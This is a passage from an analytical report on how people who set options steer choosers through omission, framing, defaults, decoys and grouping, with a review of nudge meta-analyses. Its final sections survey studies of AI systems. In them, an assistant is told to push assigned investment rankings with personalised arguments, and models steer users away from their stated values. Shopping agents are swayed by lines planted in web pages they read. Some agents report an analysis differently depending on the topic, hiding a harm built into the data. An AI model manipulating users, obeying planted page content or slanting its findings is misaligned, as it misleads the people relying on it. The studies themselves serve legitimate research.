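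This suggests a limit on the trick of pairing a favourite with somebody worse. The dean may become suspicious of the committee if it sends her Marsh, but only if she can see that he is unqualified. When Bogard and colleagues excluded 43 participants who hadn't understood that the most expensive binoculars weren't the most powerful, the effect on looking elsewhere grew from 9 to 15 percentage points. The employees who chose dominated health plans in *Choose to Lose* presumably weren't suspicious, because they hadn't noticed that the plans were dominated. A committee can also avoid suspicion by leaving out Okafor and sending two respectable candidates.

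### Options that people fail to think of

A chooser who suspects that options are missing still has to work out what they are. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, studied people facing important decisions of their own, where the full set of good options wasn't obvious. They found that people identified fewer than half of their options, even though no one was hiding any from them, and that the options they missed were as good on average as the ones they listed.

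A chooser can miss most of the options and still lose little value. Suppose a decision has ten possible options, worth 1 to 10, and someone thinks of four of them at random. Her list will lack the best option 60% of the time, but the best of her four will be worth 8.8 on average, for an average menu loss of only 1.2. A setter who removes the six options she would like most leaves her with a 4 at best, a menu loss of 6. Her own forgetfulness is therefore much less dangerous than a hostile setter, but it also makes her a poor check on one, because there is a 60% chance that she has missed any particular option he leaves out.

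Siebert and Keeney tested a remedy in four further studies. They asked people what they wanted to achieve, then used each objective as a prompt for options. This increased the number and quality of the options. For example, a dean might ask who would be best at teaching first-year students, then who would bring in the most research money, and think of a different person each time. According to *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (2016), experience also improves the quality of people's options, but prompting with objectives helps experienced and inexperienced people alike.

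The remedy depends on having a decent list of objectives. For example, a dean who thinks only about research won't find the best teacher, even if she searches hard. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research by Paul Nutt showing that firms often use too few criteria to evaluate strategic options, and that organisations make better decisions when they use more.

### Leaving the choice to somebody else

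Looking for missing options takes effort, and people may hand over a decision to avoid much less effort than that. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025), online workers faced a series of small investment decisions with three to five options each. For each decision, they could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out, or let someone called Pat choose for free. They knew that Pat tended to make the most common choices, but not what Pat had chosen in any particular case.

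Some participants had already made each decision once, and their earlier choice would stand if they kept control. This group let Pat choose 31% of the time. Participants who were seeing the decisions for the first time, and had to pick an option if they wanted control, let Pat choose 55% of the time. The fee and the information about Pat were the same for both groups. Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because people who had made the decision before but had to pick again still let Pat choose 46% of the time.

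A search committee offers a dean the same kind of relief. The easiest response to its memorandum is to take the first name, and questioning the list means redoing some of the committee's work. The experiment suggests that she would be less inclined to defer if she had already formed a view, perhaps by writing down what she wanted, and anyone she had in mind, before the memorandum arrived. But it didn't test this directly, since its participants could see every option, the stakes were a few dollars, and Pat had nothing to gain from their choices.

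Dykstra and colleagues found that participants were much more reluctant to hand over a decision to someone known to make unusual choices. That reluctance protects people when whoever sets their options has a bad reputation, but a committee that quietly leaves out Okafor and sends two good candidates will probably keep its good reputation.

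## How far framing moves choices when the options stay the same

A search committee that has sent the dean two names can still influence her choice by how it presents them. In experiments on people, presentation has shifted choices by anywhere from zero to fifty percentage points. The size of the shift depends largely on the framing method and on how undecided the choosers were.

### Gain and loss wording

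In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

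Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Suppose the value of saving *n* people is √*n*. Saving 200 is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain rescue looks better. If the harm of *n* deaths is also √*n*, 400 certain deaths count as 20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as 16.3, so the gamble looks better. Changing the wording from lives saved to deaths moves the reference point from everyone dying to everyone living.

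This setting is close to the most favourable possible for framing. The students had no earlier opinion about the programmes and faced no consequences for choosing badly, and both programmes save 200 people on average. The wording may also be slightly ambiguous, since a programme that "will save 200" might save more.

### Defaults and order

A default takes effect if the chooser does nothing. *Beyond Standard Defaults* suggests that people stay with a default because they treat it as their reference point, because giving it up feels like a loss, and because keeping it saves them the effort of comparing alternatives.

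Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested defaults in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003) by asking people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when they were donors unless they opted out. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. Compared with having no default, the opt-out default raised agreement only slightly, while the opt-in default roughly halved it.

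The size of the effect also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Collins, in *How big is the effect of a nudge?*, points out that a default may greatly increase how many people are registered as consenting to donation but hardly change how many actually donate.

A committee could use a default by telling the dean that it will offer Lindqvist the job on Friday unless the dean objects. This is more powerful than praising Lindqvist, because the dean doesn't have to be persuaded, and the offer goes ahead even if she is just too busy to respond.

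Being first on a list helps an option if the chooser takes the first acceptable one, but being last can help too. Eran Dayan and Maya Bar-Hillel reported in 2011 that dishes at the beginning or end of their section of a restaurant menu were up to twice as popular as the same dishes in the middle. That was the largest difference they found, and most diners have little at stake in choosing one starter over another. A committee that wants to put a candidate at a disadvantage this way needs a shortlist of at least three, because a list of two has no middle.

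### Grouping

In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein gave 299 people menus of six items, three from each of two categories. Each menu listed one category's items on separate lines and the other category's items together on one line, but people could choose any of the six. For example, some people saw three animal charities listed separately and three environmental charities grouped together. Everyone wrote down the name of their choice, so choosing a grouped item took no extra effort. The researchers honoured the choices of some participants picked at random.

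When each animal charity had its own line, 85% of people chose one, compared with 53% when the animal charities shared a line. Across charities, films, books and magazines, separate listing raised a category's share by an average of 36 percentage points. In another experiment, only the borders drawn around six gambles changed. When each of the three riskier gambles had its own border, 22% of people chose one of them, compared with 7% when the three shared a border. The average effect over seven experiments was 28 percentage points.

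Listing options separately can make people more likely to choose one of them even when the options are unpleasant. When 201 people imagined doing one of six household chores, 82% chose an indoor chore if the menu listed the indoor chores separately, and 44% did if it grouped them. This suggests that separate listing doesn't work by drawing attention to an option, because attention makes an unpleasant option look worse.

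Tannenbaum and colleagues instead think that people infer that an option is popular when it has its own line. In one experiment, participants estimated that a category would attract 23 percentage points more of the other respondents when its items had separate lines. This evidence is weakened by the fact that those respondents would see the same menu, so a participant who correctly predicted the layout's effect would give the same answer without thinking the items were popular in general. In a later experiment, the question about how many people would choose each category did not divide either one into items, and the layout moved the estimates by only 3.5 points.

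In that later experiment, some participants estimated each category's popularity before they saw the menu, which should have made them rely less on the layout for clues. Grouping shifted their choices by 29 points, compared with 41 for those who saw the menu first. Beliefs about popularity therefore seem to explain part of the effect, but most of it remained.

### Adding an option nobody should choose

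Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that people become more likely to choose an option if the menu also includes a decoy, meaning a similar but worse option. This conflicts with standard theories of choice, in which adding an option can make people less likely to choose an existing one but never more likely. The binoculars experiment described earlier found the same effect.

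Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019), in *Fast then Slow*, investigated how long the effect lasts. Participants had €5 to buy three litres of petrol and kept whatever they didn't spend. Each offer showed a quantity and a price, but not the price per litre. Participants could change their choice as often as they liked until time ran out. Their choice at any moment could affect their pay, so they had a reason to keep it up to date.

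Suppose a buyer can choose between three offers of petrol. The first is half a litre for €0.70, the second is 1.2 litres for €1.62, and the third is 0.4 litres for €0.75. The third is clearly worse than the first because it gives less petrol for more money, so choosing the first is a quick way to avoid the worst offer. The second is the cheapest per litre, at €1.35 compared with €1.40 for the first, but finding that out takes a little division.

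Gaudeul and Crosetto found that decoys influenced choices in the first few seconds and that the effect then faded. Some participants used the decoy to make a quick choice and kept it, some compared prices from the start, and others made a quick choice and then corrected it. By the end, a small effect remained only when the two non-decoy offers cost the same per litre, so nobody lost money by choosing the one the decoy favoured.

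The petrol task has a correct answer that people can calculate, so the effect may fade more there than in a choice between two job candidates. Earlier studies of time pressure found the opposite, that decoys and similar influences had less effect when people had to hurry. Gaudeul and Crosetto also list many failures outside their own laboratory. Decoys do less when people know the brands, when descriptions are precise, or when one option is already clearly better, and a large experiment with real consumer choices found no effect. But asking people to justify their choice strengthens the effect. A dean who has to explain an appointment to the provost may find it convenient that Lindqvist is better than Marsh in every respect, even if a third finalist would be the better hire.

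### Options that people can't have

Knowing about an unavailable option sometimes changes what people do. *Effects of the Menu of Loan Contracts on Borrower Behavior* (Abraham, Filiz-Ozbay and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which students had a loan to repay from earnings over two periods. The students could choose an easy task that paid $4 each period or a difficult one that paid $10 if they succeeded and nothing if they failed. Each student already knew her chance of success, *p*, from an earlier round of the same tasks.

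There were two repayment plans. The fixed plan took $3.20 in the first period, and a student who couldn't pay lost the chance to earn anything in the second. The income-based plan took 40% of whatever she earned in each period. The expected payoffs after repayment were:

- Easy task, either plan: $4.80
- Difficult task, income-based plan: 12*p*
- Difficult task, fixed plan: 10*p*² + 6.8*p*

With the income-based plan, the difficult task pays better on average if *p* is above 0.4. Adding the fixed plan doesn't change this threshold, because the fixed plan is the better one for the difficult task only if *p* is above 0.52. A student who cares only about expected earnings should therefore choose the same task whether or not the fixed plan is available.

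Of the students who could pick either plan, 58.4% chose the difficult task, compared with 68.9% of those who had the income-based plan and didn't know about the other. A third group learned about both plans, but almost all of them then had to take the income-based one, and 82.9% of those with no choice of plan chose the difficult task. All the differences came from students with middling chances of success (*p*), because those with a *p* of 0.25 or less always chose the easy task and those with a *p* of 0.75 or more always chose the difficult one.

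The students in the second and third groups had the same options, so the 14-point difference between them comes from what they knew about the missing plan. The estimate is imprecise because each group had fewer than 90 students, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 27 points. Abraham and colleagues suggest that students were grateful to avoid a complicated choice they might regret. Perhaps hearing about the fixed plan also drew their attention to the risk of default and made the income-based plan look like good insurance.

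People who were told about an option they couldn't have took more risk with what they had, although the usual fear is that they will resent being denied it. Whoever sets the options may therefore gain by mentioning one that isn't available.

### The dispute over size

Individual experiments may be unusual, so researchers also pool them. Most of this work is about *nudges*, changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose and don't noticeably change what the options cost. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of this size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 69%.

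Published results can make nudges look more effective than they are. Suppose a reminder's true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, and many researchers test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.2, so a result is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.39. If journals publish only the significant positive results, every published estimate will be at least about four times the true effect. One sign of such selective publication is that small studies report larger effects than big ones.

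Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the estimates using this pattern and models of which results get published. They did so once with all the results and once with only the most precise result from each study.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
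| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information, such as wording | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A corrected effect of 0.04 would raise the share choosing an option from 50% to about 52%. The evidence counts against information and assistance nudges having any effect on average. It is inconclusive for structure nudges, whose plausible range in the last column runs from zero to almost 0.5. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely within each type, so some nudges might work even where the average is zero.

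Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, if many effects are strongly positive and the average is near zero, many others must be strongly negative. Since 91% of the pooled results are positive, the models imply that researchers left the negative ones unpublished. But there may have been few negative results to begin with, if most nudges do very little and some do a lot. The data can't show which explanation is right.

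Replication Index estimates a corrected average of 0.37 for positive results alone, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60. This is good evidence that some nudges work, but a setter shouldn't expect that average from a new nudge, because she doesn't know in advance whether its result will be positive.

Some results in the pool aren't about framing. The largest, at 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days, which changed the option itself rather than how it was described. Many customers finished their plates and so ate exactly the same amount, which left little variation and made the standardised effect very large. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8 standard deviations.

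Studying organisations that keep records of every trial also avoids the problem of unpublished failures. A 2022 paper in *Econometrica* used such records from government nudge units, covering 126 trials, 243 nudges and over 23 million people. The nudges increased the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic trials. The paper attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small academic samples.

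The academic figure is also sensitive to a single study. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, show that removing a study of banana labels lowers it from 8.7 to 6.4 points, which is still more than four times the government figure. More broadly, they argue that an average over such different interventions doesn't mean much.

The government trials mostly tested letters and messages that simplified a task, reminded people about it or told them what others did. Defaults work differently because they take effect when people do nothing. If nine reminders each raised enrolment in a savings plan by 1 point and one default raised it by 40, the average would be 4.9 points, a poor estimate for either method. Research on food shows a similar gap. According to *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, an earlier review of healthy eating found that making healthy food easier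 to reach did more than labelling it or making it look attractive.

Newer reviews have mostly strengthened the case against large average effects. *How Effective Are Digital Green Nudges?* (Beermann, Enkmann and colleagues, 2024) found that digital nudges towards sustainable behaviour had an average effect indistinguishable from zero. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) covers 89 studies of messages telling people what others do about their health, and found a small average effect that disappeared after correction for publication bias. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a review of 14 meta-analyses, covering over 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants, which also found an average effect close to zero after correction. That review could not reliably identify when nudges work, perhaps because most of the meta-analyses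 were of poor quality.

As of autumn 2026, messages and reminders seem to have little effect on average. Defaults are the most promising exception, although the corrected figures cover structural nudges as a group, not defaults alone. These estimates don't apply directly to a dean with a shortlist, because most nudges try to get people to do something they might otherwise not do at all, such as save more or repair a house. The dean will appoint somebody anyway, and the committee only has to shift her choice from one candidate to another, which is closer to a laboratory experiment.

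### What weakens a frame

A frame that works by making one option look slightly better can reverse only close decisions. Suppose a dean is choosing between two candidates shortlisted by a committee, and listing a candidate first adds 2 points to how she values him. If she values Lindqvist at 8 and Marsh at 7, the committee can get Marsh appointed by listing him first, which leaves her 1 point worse off. If the other candidate were Okafor, at 10, listing Marsh first would raise him only to 9, and she would still choose Okafor. In this model she never loses more than the 2 points that the frame adds. The limit doesn't apply to a default that takes effect because she never looked at the file.

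The evidence broadly suggests that framing has less effect on people who already have firm views. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, reports that how easily people are nudged towards an option depends on whether they already wanted it. Tannenbaum and colleagues gave 801 people $10 each and asked how much they would like to share with a stranger. The answer sheet divided either the amounts below $2 or the higher amounts into finer ranges. When the higher amounts were divided, 73% gave at least $2, compared with 54% when the lower amounts were. Nearly half gave exactly $0 or $5, which suggests that they were following a simple rule about selfishness or fairness. Among the others, 76% gave at least $2 when the higher amounts were divided, compared with 32% when the lower amounts were. This larger gap is what one would expect if people with firm views ignore the layout, but it is less reliable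 evidence because it sorts people by what they gave after seeing the answer sheet.

Expertise seems to reduce the effect of grouping but not eliminate it. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe a related study in which practising physicians chose treatments for hypothetical patients, and grouping shifted their prescriptions by 11 percentage points. The average shift in the other experiments was 28 points, but the tasks were also different, so expertise may not account for all of the gap.

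A chooser who sees both wordings can detect gain and loss framing. Someone who reads that a programme will save 200 of 600 people, and then that 400 will die under it, can work out that her preference shouldn't change. Competing setters can supply the second wording. James Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) found that framing effects shrank, and sometimes vanished, when participants also met the opposing frame or discussed the problem with people who had seen it. A college could copy this by having a committee member who prefers Marsh write his own memorandum.

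*Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that telling people someone is trying to nudge them makes no difference to how susceptible they are, and neither does whether they decide automatically or after deliberation. The petrol buyers did overcome the decoy by taking more time, but they used that time to work out prices.

### When it is reasonable to respond

People who respond to a frame aren't always making a mistake. Whoever describes the options usually has a reason for choosing one description over another, and the chooser can learn something from that. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before. Someone who hears "half empty" will therefore usually be right to guess that the level has fallen, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water.

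Defaults and groupings can carry information in the same way. An employee who keeps her employer's default pension plan may assume that someone who knows about pensions picked it. A diner may assume that a restaurant gives its popular dishes their own lines. Such features aren't purely frames by Salant and Rubinstein's definition, because a rational chooser would take them into account.

Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, tested whether people adjust to how informative these features are. In each of 40 rounds, 909 participants chose one of three shapes and earned its area minus its price. Some participants saw one shape selected by default, and others saw one shape with a decoy. A third group could learn that shapes of a certain kind tended to be best. The researchers varied how often each cue pointed to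 the best option, without telling participants that the cues might be informative. After each round, participants saw what all three options would have paid.

To compare people fairly, the researchers looked at 12 rounds, mixed in with the others, in which the cues were equally uninformative for everyone in the same group. People were more likely to follow the default, or choose the option with a decoy, if that cue had pointed to the best option more often in the past. They responded to these supposed sources of bias much as they did to an ordinary clue. This may be one reason framing effects vary so much between studies.

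It also limits how far a setter can steer people toward bad options. If an employer keeps choosing bad defaults, employees who see the results should learn to ignore the defaults. However, the participants in this experiment had unusually good conditions for learning, because they made many similar choices and always found out how the other options would have done. A dean may appoint one philosopher in five years, and if she follows the committee's ordering and hires Marsh, she will never see how Lindqvist would have performed.

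A sensible chooser can follow the information even when it is inaccurate. If search committees usually put their strongest candidate first, the dean is right to give the first name some extra credit. A committee that wants Marsh can exploit this by listing him first, without writing anything false about either candidate. The dean would then be reasoning soundly from a mistaken belief about the committee.

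## Whether AI systems steer, and are steered, in the same way

The committee that writes the dean's memorandum could be an AI system, and so could the dean who reads it. Chat assistants already recommend investments, and software agents shop for their users. Researchers have begun to repeat experiments on framing and influence with an AI system in one of the two roles.

Interpreting their results requires distinguishing steering that somebody instructed or trained an AI system to do from steering it does without being asked. This distinction matters less with people. When researchers choose which way a system steers, an experiment can show how far it moves people, but not how often it would try to steer them unasked.

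### An assistant with an assigned opinion

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real, but their names were hidden. Participants saw market data for each company and the arguments for and against it. They then discussed their ranking with a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again.

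The software gave the assistant one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of what the participant thought, with instructions to present that ranking as its own judgment. The assistant defended its top choice, compared the companies in pairs while conceding a strength of the lower-ranked one, and summed up. It could use only facts that the participant could also see. It had to remind participants that the decision was theirs and could not ask them to change that decision.

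The assistant also knew the age, job, income, household, location and values of half of the participants, and had to connect every argument to something in their lives. It might tell one of them, "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Among these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The researchers also had the assistant match its writing style to the personalities of half of the participants, which made no reliable difference.

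Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company has to move to turn one into the other. With three companies, the distance is 0, 2 or 4. On average, participants started 2.65 from the assistant's ranking. They moved 1.48 closer if the assistant used personal arguments and 0.98 closer if it didn't.

Every participant talked to an assistant that was arguing for a particular ranking, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway. But changes of mind unrelated to the assistant wouldn't have moved people towards its ranking. Of the six possible rankings, one is at distance 0 from the assistant's, two are at distance 2 and three are at distance 4, which averages 2.67. Participants began at about that distance, so ranking the companies again at random would have left them about as far away on average. The movement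 is therefore good evidence that the assistant influenced them, even without personal arguments.

Noticing the personalisation didn't seem to protect people. On seven-point scales, participants who heard personal arguments rated the advice as much more tailored to them (5.57, compared with 3.39) and felt more influenced by it (5.20, compared with 4.46). They did not rate the assistant as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. However, these are group averages, so the people who noticed most may still have resisted most. To find out, researchers would have to make some participants more aware of the personalisation than others.

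Personal arguments may also have had less effect than the rankings suggest. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings shifted towards the assistant's view by almost exactly the same amount with and without personal arguments. Perhaps the personal arguments mainly changed rankings that were already close. Nobody invested any money. All three companies were also reasonable choices, so changing a ranking wasn't necessarily a mistake.

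### Pushing without instructions

GPT-5.4 argued for a ranking because the researchers told it to. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) looked at what assistants do without such an instruction. They tested 25 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on six behaviours, using 500 simulated user messages for each behaviour. They had OpenAI's o3 score the replies by deducting points from a maximum of ten, then converted the averages to percentages. Two of the behaviours concern pushing users towards a decision.

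In one set of messages, a user must choose between an unusual value they have stated and something more conventional, such as money. In an invented example, a user who loves palindromes is considering a more expensive flat because its number is 1221. The assistant scores well if it helps her act on that value, and badly if it steers her towards the cheaper flat. The average score was 42.1%. Meta's models scored highest, at 56.2%, followed by xAI's at 52.0%, while Anthropic's scored lowest, at 25.1%.

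In another set, a user asks the assistant to make a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on its answer. The assistant scores well if it returns the decision to the user.

| Models | Average score for handing back the decision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

Averages for a developer can hide large differences between its models. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 48.8%, GPT-4.1 3.5% and GPT-4.1 Mini 2.1%. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

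Anthropic's models were the best at handing back decisions and the worst at respecting odd values, so a general tendency to steer can't explain both results. The palindrome messages are better evidence of unprompted steering. In the other messages, the user asked for a decision and got one, which is more like the investors letting Pat choose for them than a committee hiding a candidate. The developers' training presumably shaped both behaviours, but we can't tell from the test whether anyone intended them.

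A low score isn't always bad. For example, a friend who asks whether a palindrome is really worth an extra $50,000 may be helping the buyer. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the scores as a ranking or a target.

The newest models in the test included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Behaviour can change quickly between versions. The test also measured whether models declined to take on roles such as a user's boyfriend or financial adviser, and Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on this, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%.

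### When an AI system picks the shortlist

Neither of these studies let the assistant hide an option, although omission was the committee's most effective method. A direct test would give an AI system a full pool of options and have it send a person a shortlist. Researchers could then compare the person's choice with the one they would have made from the whole pool. The closest studies found in a limited search don't do this.

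*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a theoretical model of an assistant that shows a shopper the two products best for her. Even if the assistant identifies both correctly, the pairing can lead her to choose the wrong one because she focuses too much on whatever stands out in the comparison.

Suppose laptop A is worth $1,000 to a shopper and costs $600, a gain of $400. Laptop B is worth $700 to her and costs $350, a gain of $350. A is worth 43% more than B but costs 71% more, so the price stands out. If she gives price one and a half times its proper weight, A looks like a gain of $100 and B like a gain of $175. She buys B and ends up $50 worse off than if she had bought A. If the assistant had instead paired A with laptop C, which is worth $900 to her and costs $560, a gain of $340, she would have bought A. A is worth 11% more than C and costs only 7% more, so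 quality would have stood out. The assistant caused her mistake by showing her B, a better second option than C. In the report's terms, her menu loss is zero and her choice loss is $50.

*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) is also theoretical. It models how many options a shopping assistant should show when a longer list is more likely to include something the customer loves but takes more effort to read. The assistant's only goal in this model is to help the customer, but it has no direct information about the customer's tastes, so it leaves out good options by accident, as the committee did when it lost Okafor's file.

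*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI agents and people chose from the same long lists. The agents' choices were less distinctive and less varied than the people's. An agent with the same tendency might fill a shortlist with popular options and leave out the unusual one a user would have liked best, which would be unprompted steering by omission. This is a guess, because the agents in the experiment made the final choice themselves.

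### AI systems as shoppers

There is more evidence on AI systems as choosers. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, a tool that changes web pages before an agent reads them. They used it in a simulated online shop, where an agent viewed two similar products in separate tabs and put one in the basket. In some trials, they added a line to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made it a top pick. They also gave the same choices to 30 people, each of whom made 50.

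The 17 models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and smaller versions of each; OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini; Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; Llama 4 Maverick and Scout; and DeepSeek R1. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for people and for some of the models.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line | Seen first |
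|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | −2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 | −35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 88.8 |

In Cherep and colleagues' data, nine of the 17 models responded less to the added lines than people did, although the estimate for people is rough because it is based on only 30 people. For the added lines, then, the data don't support their conclusion that the agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured.

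The agents responded most strongly to ratings and prices, which aren't frames. The user had expressed no preferences, so it was sensible for an agent to pick the better-rated or cheaper of two similar products. Order is a cleaner test because it carries no information about the products. When ratings differed, order had a statistically significant effect on only four models, but its effect on GPT-4.1 Nano was overwhelming. When the researchers paired products with equal ratings, order affected 13 models, and 12 of those favoured the product they saw second.

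The added lines also had more effect when the products were otherwise alike. When price and rating were equal, they raised a product's chances of being chosen by 53 percentage points for GPT-5, 56 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 62 for GPT-4o. There is no comparable figure for people, because they saw only pairs in which ratings and prices could differ. As with the dean's shortlist, a frame that reverses a near-tie may do the chooser little harm.

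Agents can also show a large shift in their choices because they are so alike. Suppose 100 shoppers have preferences between two products that are spread evenly, from 10 points in favour of the first to 10 points in favour of the second. A badge that adds 1 point to the first product changes only about five of their choices. If the shoppers are instead 100 copies of one model, all of which prefer the second product by half a point, the same badge changes all 100 choices. The badge shifts each preference by the same amount in both cases, but a seller who finds the right badge gains far more when the shoppers are copies.

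Users have some control over this. In a further test on six of the models, telling the agent that its user doesn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the added lines. Telling it that the user highly values expert recommendations made it follow the lines almost every time.

Agents also have trouble with long menus. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants searched a simulated market for businesses on behalf of customers, who generally ended up worse off when the assistants received more search results. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, and tended to accept early proposals. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on its list. The researchers suspect that the extra results confused some models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. If so, a shorter menu could help these agents, as it helps customers who misjudge mattresses,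 but it would also give whoever shortens it influence over the agents.

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them at the frontier. The researchers planted every cue in the shopping experiments, so the results show how agents respond to steering, not how often real shops attempt it.

### Agents that operate screens

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent used a web browser to buy six groceries from a simulated shop, choosing between two products for each. Half of the 3,600 agents ran with the model's reasoning switched off and half with it set high.

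In one version of the shop, one product in each pair was already selected. In another, one product was labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers made each product the target equally often, so without a nudge an agent should pick the target half the time.

| Version of the shop | Chose the target, no reasoning | Chose the target, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
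| Target already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label on target | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning made the agents slightly less likely to accept a default and slightly more likely to follow the label, but some models changed much more. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, roughly the rate at which it would choose that option with no default. For GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning raised the share following the label from 91% to 99%.

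Halimeh and colleagues conclude that more reasoning redirects an agent's susceptibility instead of removing it. But following the label isn't clearly a mistake. The user asked the agent to buy food for a meal with friends and gave no preferences, so other customers' greater satisfaction with one brand of pasta is a decent reason to buy it. An agent that thinks longer should probably give that reason more weight. The default is better evidence of a framing effect, although even there the agent had little reason to prefer the other product.

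The agents also responded more than the human participants in the 2021 experiment on which Halimeh and colleagues based their shop. The comparison is loose because they did not test people alongside the agents.

In *Agentic Marketing*, Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026) registered a plan in April for an experiment that would avoid both problems. In it, 200 people and a set of AI models would make the same choices between pairs of simple lotteries, with one lottery in each pair strictly better than the other. In half the choices, the researchers would promote the worse lottery with a common marketing technique, such as a badge or a default, so anyone who followed the marketing would clearly be making a mistake.

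### The same data under another name

An AI agent that analyses evidence for someone else is both chooser and setter, because it picks a method and a conclusion and then frames the evidence for the reader of its report. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested whether the name of a topic affects this work. The August 2026 results cover four agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

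In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were identical except that the exposure was called alcohol in some runs, COVID-19 vaccination in others and "X" in the rest. Yang had built a harmful effect into the data. An agent would find it by adjusting for differences between patients that existed before the exposure. It could also adjust for follow-up visits and medication, which came after the exposure, but this would hide much of the harm. If an exposure makes people ill, and ill people see the doctor more often, then comparing only people with the same number of visits misses some of the harm.

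Three of the four agents consistently found harm when the exposure was alcohol but usually didn't when it was vaccination. GLM-5.2, for example, reported harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccination runs. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached the same verdict whatever the exposure was called. The agents showed a similar pattern when they looked for fraud in an election supposedly held in Venezuela or the United States, and when they estimated an attacker's chances in a war between Turkey and Cyprus or China and Taiwan. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts were steady on the war but varied somewhat on the election.

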